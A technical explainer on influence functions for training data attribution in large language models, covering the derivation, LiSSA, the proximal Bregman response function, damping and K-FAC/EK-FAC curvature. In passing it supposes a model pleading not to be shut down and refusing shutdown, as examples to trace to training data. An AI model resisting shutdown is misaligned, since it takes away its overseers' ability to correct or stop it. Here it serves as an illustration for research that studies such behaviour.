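# Influence functions for large language models with K-FAC and EK-FAC curvature approximations

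## What do influence functions measure, and why are they costly to compute?

Training data attribution means working out which training examples contributed to a given behaviour of a machine-learning model, and by how much. An influence function, one of the main tools for this, is a first-order estimate of how some quantity computed from the model would change if one training example got slightly more weight. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s for models with a handful of parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, August 2023), by researchers at the University of Toronto and Anthropic, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

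A language model's output does not show which training data led to it. When a model solves a mathematics problem or pleads with a user not to shut it down, it may be nearly copying a single document or using something it learned from thousands of loosely related ones. Training data attribution is a way to tell these cases apart. Its more routine uses include cleaning up training sets and tracing outputs in copyright disputes, both of which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists. In June 2026, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still described attribution as a fundamental open problem.

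Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would have changed if a certain document had been missing from the training set. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again from the start without that document and measuring the difference. For a large model, each retraining run takes a great deal of compute, and a full answer would require one run per training example. An influence function replaces these runs with an estimate that needs only the model already trained.

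### Parameters, loss and gradients

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions were. It is the sum, over the sequence, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

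Training lowers a model's average loss over a huge body of text. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves all the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. At a minimum of the average loss, individual examples still have nonzero gradients that point in different directions, but these gradients average to zero.

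Influence functions also require the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. The higher the curvature in a given direction, the more the loss rises when the parameters move a small distance that way.

### Deriving the influence function

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$. Training on $N$ examples aims at the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss

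$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example, $z_m$, some extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters then depend on that weight, and statisticians call the dependence the response function:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{J}(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta).$$

A weight of $\epsilon=1/N$ corresponds to adding one copy of $z_m$ to the training set. If $z_m$ is already there, $\epsilon=-1/N$ corresponds to deleting it. Retraining with either weight would give the exact value of the response function at that weight. The influence function is the slope of the response function at $\epsilon=0$, which is used to approximate these values linearly.

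To get the slope, start from the fact that the gradient of the reweighted objective is zero at its minimum:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

There is usually no way to solve this equation for $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ directly. The implicit function theorem removes the need. As long as the Hessian $H=\nabla^2\mathcal{J}(\theta^\star)$ is invertible, the theorem guarantees that $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ is a smooth function near $\epsilon=0$, so that one may differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term gives $H$ times the unknown slope. The second gives $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$, plus a piece multiplied by $\epsilon$ that vanishes at zero. Rearranging,

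$$\left.\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

The gradient on the right measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters in each direction, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The parameters barely move in directions where moving would sharply increase the loss on the other examples, but they move far in directions where that loss is nearly flat.

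A displacement in billions of parameters is hard to interpret, so the last step is to translate it into something observable. In the language-model work this is a query: a prompt and a completion whose probability one wants to trace back to training text. One of the queries of Grosse and colleagues has the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". The measured quantity is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt, $f(\theta)=\log p(\text{completion}\mid\text{prompt};\theta)$. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_m$ on it is

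$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star).$$

This score multiplied by $1/N$ estimates how much adding $z_m$ once would change the completion's log-probability. A positive score means that more of this text would make the completion more likely. A stretch of training text with a high score is called an influential sequence.

The first-order estimate of the change is linear in $\epsilon$, so adding an example (a weight of $+1/N$) and removing it (a weight of $-1/N$) give changes of equal size and opposite sign. Papers differ in which of the two they describe. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) defines the score for removal, and its formula has no minus sign in front. The ranking of examples by strength is the same under either convention.

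Comparing gradients without the inverse Hessian takes far less computation but can give misleading results. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) demonstrates this on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 appeared harmful when the Hessian was left out, because pixel values are never negative. With the full formula, many training 7s turned out to make the classifier less sure that the test image was a 7.

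### A worked example

The calculation is short when the model has one parameter. For example, the value $\theta$ that best fits the numbers 2, 4 and 6 under the squared loss $L(z,\theta)=\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ is their mean, 4. The gradient for a number $z$ is $\theta-z$, and the Hessian is 1.

If we now add the number 10, its gradient at $\theta=4$ is $-6$, so the slope of the response is 6. With $\epsilon=1/3$, the formula predicts a shift of 2. The true mean of 2, 4, 6 and 10 is 5.5, a shift of 1.5, so the prediction is a third too large.

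The exact shift in this example is $6\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, while the straight-line estimate is $6\epsilon$. The estimate is too large because it ignores the curvature that the new number adds to the objective. If we start with 300 numbers instead of three, still with mean 4, $\epsilon$ falls to 1/300. The estimated shift is then 0.0200, and the true shift is 0.0199.

The symmetry between adding and removing a point fails in the same way. For the values 2, 4 and 6, the formula gives a shift in the mean of $+0.67$ for adding a second 6 and $-0.67$ for deleting the existing one. The true shifts are $+0.5$ and $-1$.

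A query adds a second approximation, which treats the queried quantity as linear in $\theta$. Suppose this quantity is the log-probability of observing a 7 under a bell curve of variance 1 centred on $\theta$. At $\theta=4$, it rises at a rate of 3 per unit of $\theta$. The estimated gain from adding the 10 to three numbers is therefore $3\times2=6$, but the actual gain is about 3.4. With 300 numbers, the estimated gain is 0.0600 and the actual gain is 0.0596.

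The estimate is local, so it is accurate only when the reweighted example is a small part of the training data. One sequence in a corpus of billions is a very small part. A large group of documents may not be, and adding up its members' scores extends the linear approximation much further from the point where it was accurate. For this reason, Koh and Liang left the effect of whole subpopulations as an open question. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training has reached it, and neither condition normally holds for neural networks.

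### From robust statistics to deep learning

The mean also shows why statisticians wanted such a tool. In the example, the influence of a new number is its distance from the current mean, which has no upper limit, so one wild measurement can shift the estimate by any amount. Robust statistics is the study of estimators that limit this effect. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how sensitive various estimators are to small disturbances, including trimmed means, which discard extreme values. Others, notably R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg, turned related ideas into a diagnostic for regression. One data set in their 1980 paper had only 24 observations and 10 parameters.

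Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning. They checked the estimates against leave-one-out retraining, first on a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. The match was looser for a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, with a correlation of 0.86 over the top 100 images. Both models are very small, and the second result in particular is little evidence of how well the method works on a model a million times larger.

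In one of their demonstrations, influence scores helped find the cause of a model's errors. They trained the model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, using records of about 20,000 patients. Before training, they removed most of the children so that three of the remaining four were readmitted. The model then made errors on many children in the test set. Inspecting its parameters did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 patient features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for a misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

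### The inverse Hessian

Two parts of the formula take a lot of computation. One is the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), which is the inverse of the curvature matrix multiplied by a gradient.

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that makes about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, which no computer can store. Inverting the matrix is even less feasible, since the number of operations grows roughly with the cube of the number of parameters. Any practical method has to estimate $H^{-1}v$ without constructing $H$ in full.

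This is possible because multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. One can estimate this rate by moving the parameters slightly along $v$ and comparing the new gradient with the old one, or compute it exactly. The remaining problem is to use many multiplications by $H$ to compute one multiplication by its inverse.

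LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, does so with a geometric series. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed it as a training algorithm for simple models whose loss has a single valley, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions. For an ordinary number $a$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$$

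One can build up this sum by starting from $r_0=1$ and repeating $r_j=1+(1-a)\,r_{j-1}$. With $a=0.5$ the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. LiSSA is the same recursion with a matrix in place of $a$ and a vector in place of 1:

$$r_j=v+(I-\alpha\tilde H)\,r_{j-1},\qquad r_0=v.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\tilde H$ is an estimate of the Hessian from a small random batch of training data, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that keeps the series from diverging. After enough steps, $\alpha r_j$ is close to $H^{-1}v$. Each step requires one Hessian-vector product.

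The recursion can need thousands of steps because $\alpha$ must be small enough for the direction of highest curvature, and the curvature of a trained network varies enormously between directions. In a direction where $\alpha$ times the curvature is 0.01, the recursion takes about 460 steps to come within one per cent of the right answer, and at 0.001 it takes about 4,600. Stopping early underestimates the low-curvature components, which Wang and colleagues found are essential to good influence estimates. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps for their digit classifier, although a single run already picked out the most influential images. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) included LiSSA runs of 500 to 10,000 steps in its comparison of solvers.

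Because the Hessian is symmetric, one can apply its inverse to the query gradient $v$ first and then compare the result with each training gradient. This takes one inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) per query instead of one per training example. But the LiSSA recursion uses $v$ at every step, so it has to start again for each new query. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) rewrites LiSSA as gradient descent on the objective $\tfrac12u^{\top}Hu-u^{\top}v$, whose minimum is at $u=H^{-1}v$. Each query therefore requires its own small optimization run, over a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters.

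Klochkov and Liu also think LiSSA's reputation is somewhat worse than it deserves. Users have tended to guess the scaling factor, batch size and number of steps, and a bad guess can keep the recursion from converging. They show how to set all three from the curvature's largest value and its total over all directions, which can be estimated in advance. For two language models with 7 billion parameters, they recommend 1,000 steps for Llama-1 and 2,000 for Mistral, assuming a fairly large constant is added to the curvature for stability. Their code runs on a single machine with four GPUs. This makes a handful of queries feasible, but hundreds of queries would still each need their own run. The alternative is to replace the Hessian with a structured approximation, such as K-FAC or EK-FAC, that can be inverted once and reused for every query.

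### A gradient for every candidate

The other computationally demanding step is computing the gradient $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$ of each training example under consideration. This takes little compute when scoring a few known documents against a query, but usually the aim is to find the influential documents, which requires a separate gradient for every candidate.

Computing a gradient takes the same forward and backward pass through the network that training does. Searching the entire pretraining corpus therefore costs about as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars for the models of 2023. A naive search would repeat this computation for each new query. Saving the gradients is also impractical, because each one contains a number for every parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, that is 14 gigabytes for every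 training sequence.

A faster IHVP does not reduce this computation, which remains a problem. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) presents a software library that runs several attribution methods, including EK-FAC, on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four GPUs. Its speed tests scored 512 training sequences per run, a tiny fraction of any pretraining corpus.

Before 2023, the two computational demands together had kept influence functions from being applied to large language models. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues had come closest in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), which replaced LiSSA with a method that finds a few directions of highest curvature once, stores them, and ignores the rest. On an image classifier with 800,000 parameters, LiSSA was about 10,000 times slower than this method. Their largest model was a vision transformer, an image-recognition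 network, with 300 million parameters, and finding 200 directions for it took 15 hours on one four-core accelerator. When they used the scores to find deliberately mislabelled images, the method did only slightly better than a baseline that ignored curvature, so the experiment showed more clearly that the computation was possible at that size than that it was worthwhile. No larger model was used until the Toronto and Anthropic study, whose largest had more than 170 times as many parameters.

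## What do the estimates mean for a neural network?

The influence formula requires that the loss have a unique minimum, that training reach it, and that the Hessian there be invertible. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets all these conditions, but a large neural network normally meets none of them, so it is unclear what the formula computes for a language model.

### How networks break the assumptions

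Large networks usually have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings give the same loss. The example of the mean shows the problem if we give the model two parameters and let it predict their sum, $\theta_1+\theta_2$. Any pair that adds up to 4 fits the numbers 2, 4 and 6 equally well. The Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its curvature is 2 in the direction where both parameters rise together, and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A matrix with zero curvature in some direction has no inverse. If we add the number 10, the change in the parameters is also not unique, because any pair that sums to 5.5 is now optimal. The pair that training finds depends on the starting values.

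Training also tends to stop before reaching a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting. The average gradient is then not zero, although the derivation begins by setting it to zero.

Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative curvature, meaning the loss bends downwards in some directions. In those directions the inverse Hessian has the wrong sign, so the formula predicts that adding an example will move the parameters in a way that raises the loss on that example. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a lowest curvature of about −5 in an image-recognition network. The regularization in its experiments was around 0.0001, far too small to cancel this. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports extremely large negative values for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight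 model. That result is only indicative, because it comes from a small public text collection and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data.

Schioppa and colleagues proved that a local version of the result holds without a unique minimum, provided the Hessian is invertible and the average gradient is zero at the trained parameters. The reweighted loss then also has a point of zero gradient nearby, and the formula gives its position to first order. However, a network retrained from scratch is not guaranteed to end up at that point.

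### Tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with small networks that classify iris flowers from four measurements, for which they could invert the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a training penalty on large parameter values, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

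The estimates were mostly worse for larger networks. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the hardest test image was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ResNet-50 reached 0.36. These figures are all for networks trained with weight decay, but three of the five networks tested on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it. For the 2,600-parameter network, the estimates were good for the most influential training images and much worse for images lower in the ranking.

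Their largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For two test images, the correlations were below 0.15. However, training for two more passes over the full data changed the loss on one of those images by 0.68. Removing a single photograph probably has a much smaller effect, so the low correlations may reflect noise in the retraining results as much as errors in the estimates.

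In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the design of such tests causes part of the mismatch. They ran the iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They also objected to rank correlation as a measure. In one example, two networks both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the estimates matched the true loss changes well, apart from scale, for only one of them.

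Another objection concerns how Basu and colleagues retrained the network. To save compute, they removed an example and continued training from the trained parameters instead of starting again from random ones. This is a fair test only if the network stays near the minimum it had found. When Epifano and colleagues did the same with a digit classifier, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the network had left that minimum.

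The iris result is a weaker reply than it seems, because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer. With the other layers fixed, the loss is convex in the remaining parameters, which removes much of the difficulty. On larger networks, they too found that the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They concluded that the validation procedure is flawed, which does not show that the estimates are accurate, and they could not determine exactly where the procedure fails.

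### Five sources of mismatch

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the mismatch comes from. The paper shares two authors with the 2023 language-model study. For each of 20 randomly chosen training examples, they removed that example alone and computed a series of models leading from full retraining to the influence estimate, each differing from the previous one by a single change. They measured each step as the average distance between consecutive models' outputs on the training data.

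| Source of mismatch | Change made at this step | ResNet-20, handwritten digits | Small transformer, news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Continue from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch | 4.4 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | 4.1 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's outputs | 4.9 | 61.7 |
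| Linearization error | Replace the network and the loss with local approximations | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | Compute the result with LiSSA instead of by optimization | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The distances are comparable only within a column. For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the mismatch, although the proximity gap was close to zero in a few cases. The linearization and solver errors were usually tiny. They were largest in the transformer, the only language model tested, where they added up to about 5 per cent of the total. That transformer had two layers, so the experiment doesn't show how large these errors are in a model with billions of parameters.

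Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for linearization and the solver, because only those steps move the result away from the quantity the estimate is meant to compute. The three gaps are differences between that quantity and the result of retraining. Such a difference can be an advantage, as the non-convergence gap shows. Suppose we fit the mean of 300 numbers whose mean is 4, but stop training at $\theta=3$. If we then add the number 10 and train to the minimum, the parameter moves by 1.02, but 1.00 of that would have happened without the new number, because training continued. The influence estimate at $\theta=3$ is 0.023, which leaves out the effect of the extra training.

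They confirmed this on four small networks. They continued training each network twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and measured the difference in test loss. On the digit data, the correlation between the influence estimates and these differences rose from 0.21 to 0.73. On a data set about the energy use of buildings, it rose from 0.44 to 0.92.

Their results also differ from those of Basu and colleagues on depth, which had no strong relationship with any of the five components. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error, and weight decay reduced all five components. Removing larger groups of examples sharply increased the linearization error.

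### The proximal Bregman response function

The model reached after the non-convergence step is what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of fitting a trained model to one more example while holding it close to its present outputs and parameters. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum, and $h(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's outputs on training input $x_i$. For an added example $z_m$, the PBRF is

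$$\theta^s(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta^s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function at one point lies above its tangent line drawn at another. Here the convex function is the loss $\ell_i$ as a function of the outputs:

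$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla\ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

Because the tangent is subtracted, fitting the training data better no longer lowers $D_i$. For a language model, $D_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the trained model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.7, ordinary training would push that probability towards 1, but $D_i$ keeps it near 0.7.

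The second term is the loss on the added example, with weight $\epsilon$, as in the classical response function. The third term penalizes any change in the parameters, even one that leaves the outputs on the training data unchanged. Its strength $\lambda$ is a small positive number called the damping.

Both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$ and can never be negative. So when $\epsilon=0$ the trained parameters minimize this objective exactly, even if they do not minimize the training loss, and the implicit function theorem applies again. Setting the gradient to zero gives

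$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^{\top}\big(\nabla\ell_i(y_i)-\nabla\ell_i(y_i^s)\big)+\epsilon\nabla L(z_m,\theta)+\lambda(\theta-\theta^s)=0,$$

where $y_i$ and $y_i^s$ are the new and old outputs, and $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. The difference in brackets is zero there, so the terms containing second derivatives of the network drop out. What remains is

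$$\left.\frac{d\theta^s}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s),\qquad G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i.$$

$H_i$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs only, and is small compared with the full Hessian. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss but treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters.

Researchers had already been using the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian as a practical substitute for the true Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula with this matrix gives the exact influence for the PBRF, though it remains an approximation for the training loss. The full Hessian equals $G$ plus a residual, which depends on the curvature of the network and on how far its predictions are from the training labels. The residual disappears if the model predicts every label almost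 perfectly, which a language model cannot do for ordinary text. Hong and colleagues note that dropping the residual may discard useful information about curvature as well as the negative values that cause problems.

### Damping

The damped matrix always has an inverse because its curvature is positive in every direction. The curvature of $G$ in a direction $v$ is an average of terms $(J_iv)^{\top}H_i(J_iv)$. None of these terms is negative, because the loss is convex in the outputs, but the curvature can be zero, as in the example with two parameters. Damping adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which makes it at least $\lambda$.

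Inverting the matrix multiplies the gradient's component in a direction of curvature $c$ by $1/(c+\lambda)$ instead of $1/c$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the value Bae and colleagues used in most of their experiments, this makes almost no difference where the curvature is 1. The multiplier falls from 1,000 to 500 where the curvature is 0.001, and from 100,000 to about 990 where it is 0.00001. So all directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ get nearly the same multiplier. If $\lambda$ is larger than every curvature value, the ranking of examples is close to the ranking from comparing gradients alone.

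Low-curvature directions carry useful information, so too much damping makes the estimates worse. Wang and colleagues tested this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The score fell on two image datasets when they kept only the high-curvature directions. They also showed that stopping LiSSA early has the same effect as adding damping of roughly one divided by the product of the scaling factor and the number of steps. A user who chooses a very small $\lambda$ but runs too few steps therefore uses more damping than intended.

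Too little damping also lowers accuracy. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that the LDS often rises and then falls as $\lambda$ grows. The definition of the PBRF also includes $\lambda$, so changing it changes the target as well as the stability of the calculation. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

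### A nearby model instead of a retrained one

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the estimates a definite meaning for networks that have many equivalent minima or have not finished training. It also makes them easier to check, because one can compute the PBRF by optimizing its objective from the trained parameters instead of starting again from random ones. On digit classifiers of five designs, the estimated changes in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, and −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch.

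Bae and colleagues defined the PBRF so that it differs from the influence estimate only through linearization and solver errors, which makes the high correlations less impressive. The correlations show that the calculation is accurate, but not that the PBRF is the right quantity to calculate. A separate experiment offers some evidence of practical value. After randomly relabelling a tenth of the digit images, they ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20 per cent of the PBRF ranking uncovered more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, and ranking by the influence estimates worked similarly well.

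Under this reinterpretation, the estimates no longer predict the effect of retraining the model without a given example. Suppose a story about a lonely computer has a high influence on a model's refusal to be shut down. This means that if we adjusted the finished model to fit the story slightly better, while keeping the rest of its behaviour fixed, the refusal would become more likely. A model trained from scratch without the story might still refuse to be shut down.

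Schioppa and colleagues found a similar limit with a different method. They trained networks on slightly reweighted data and found that influence estimates predicted the change in parameters for only a limited number of steps, after which the runs with and without reweighting diverged too much. They concluded that the estimates describe a short period of further training. Within that period, the estimates were useful for correcting individual wrong predictions, which took a few training steps on influential examples.

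Researchers now use the PBRF as a standard of comparison. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, uses it instead of retraining to evaluate estimates for groups of examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) still count the shift away from leave-one-out retraining among the method's theoretical limitations, but add that retraining is an unsteady target because its results vary with the randomness of training. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates on language models against the PBRF, but left open how well it captures the effects of training that they wanted to understand.

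## How do K-FAC and EK-FAC make the curvature invertible?

Damping makes the Gauss-Newton Hessian invertible, but for a model with billions of parameters the matrix is far too large to store. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) approximates each layer's block of the matrix as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, which can be inverted directly. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each one.

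### Origins in faster training

Both methods began as ways to speed up training. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC for natural gradient descent, which Shun-Ichi Amari had proposed in 1998. Natural gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss most for a given change in the model's predictions, rather than for a given change in the parameters, as ordinary gradient descent does. It finds this direction by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes in the parameters. The inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP) in an influence function is the same kind of calculation.

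Some earlier methods kept only the diagonal of the matrix, which ignores interactions between parameters. Others computed each training step iteratively, sometimes with hundreds of matrix-vector products. In *On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons*, Heskes (2000) had already approximated the Fisher matrix layer by layer with much the same algebra as K-FAC, but chose the damping by hand. Martens and Grosse adjusted it automatically during training. They also estimated one of the two small matrices by sampling, which made the method practical for networks with many outputs.

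They tested K-FAC on three deep networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per step than well-tuned gradient descent, and was much faster in computing time. Much of this advantage depended on momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Without momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the baseline, which used its own form of momentum.

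The original K-FAC method applied only to fully connected layers, which use each weight once per input. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (Grosse and Martens, 2016) extended it to image-recognition networks that reuse their weights at every position in an image. These networks trained several times faster with K-FAC than with carefully tuned gradient descent. *Distributed Second-order Optimization using Kronecker-factored Approximations* (Ba, Grosse and Martens, 2017) developed a version for parallel hardware. *Kronecker-factored Curvature Approximations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Martens, Ba and Johnson, 2018) extended the method to networks that reuse their weights at every step of a sequence.

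George, Laurent and colleagues, at MILA in Montreal and Facebook AI Research, introduced EK-FAC in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018). Like K-FAC, it was designed to speed up training. Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions.

### The Fisher matrix and sampled labels

The Fisher matrix is an average over gradients, each multiplied by its own transpose. Take an input $x$ from the training data, draw a label $\hat y$ at random from the model's own predictions, and compute the gradient of that label's log-probability. Then

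$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(\cdot\mid x,\theta)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid x,\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid x,\theta)^{\top}\Big].$$

Grosse and colleagues call these gradients pseudo-gradients, because the labels come from the model instead of the training data.

A language model ends with a softmax function, which converts a raw score for each token in the vocabulary into a probability. For such a model, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. To see this, write $z$ for the vector of scores, $p$ for the vector of probabilities, and $e_{\hat y}$ for a vector with a 1 at the drawn token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of $\log p_{\hat y}$ with respect to $z$ is $e_{\hat y}-p$. Averaging over draws from $p$ gives

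$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_{\hat y}-p)(e_{\hat y}-p)^{\top}\big]=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

The Hessian of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to $z$ is this same matrix for any true token $y$. It is the middle factor $H_i$ in $G=\frac1N\sum_i J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is $J_i^{\top}(e_{\hat y}-p)$, so the average in $F$ equals $G$.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) showed that the two matrices agree for a wider class of output distributions, the exponential families. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) gives a short proof. In these distributions, the label appears in the log-probability only in a term that is linear in the network's outputs, so the second derivatives with respect to those outputs do not depend on the label.

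This equality matters because backpropagation already computes everything needed to estimate $F$. But the labels have to be sampled from the model's predictions. Suppose there are two tokens in the vocabulary, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The curvature along the first token's score is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$. Sampled labels give the same value on average, since $0.99\times0.01^2+0.01\times0.99^2=0.0099$. The true label instead gives 0.0001 if it is the likely token, which is 99 times too small, or 0.98 if it is the unlikely one, which is 99 times too large. These errors cancel over many examples only if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. The matrix computed from true labels is called the empirical Fisher.

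For a language model, sampling applies only to the labels. The model reads the real text as input at every position, and a sampled token replaces the real next token only when computing the loss. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this looks odd, since the labels no longer match the text, but it is the correct way to estimate $G$. Sampling the labels requires an extra backward pass, and Martens and Grosse found that one such pass per batch gave a good estimate.

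### Factoring the curvature of a layer

Consider a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. It multiplies the input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $P$ rows and $M$ columns to give $s=Wa$, and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of $s$. (A bias term fits the same scheme if we append a constant 1 to $a$.) Let $g$ be the pseudo-gradient with respect to $s$, or output gradient for short. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $a_j$ and contributes to $s_i$, so its derivative is $g_ia_j$. For the whole weight matrix,

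$$\mathcal{D}W=g\,a^{\top}.$$

This is an outer product: $P+M$ numbers determine all $PM$ derivatives.

To write down the curvature, we need the derivatives as one long vector. Let $\operatorname{vec}$ stack the columns of a matrix on top of each other. The Kronecker product of two matrices, written $\otimes$, multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second:

$$A\otimes S=\begin{pmatrix}A_{11}S&A_{12}S&\cdots\\A_{21}S&A_{22}S&\cdots\\\vdots&\vdots&\ddots\end{pmatrix}.$$

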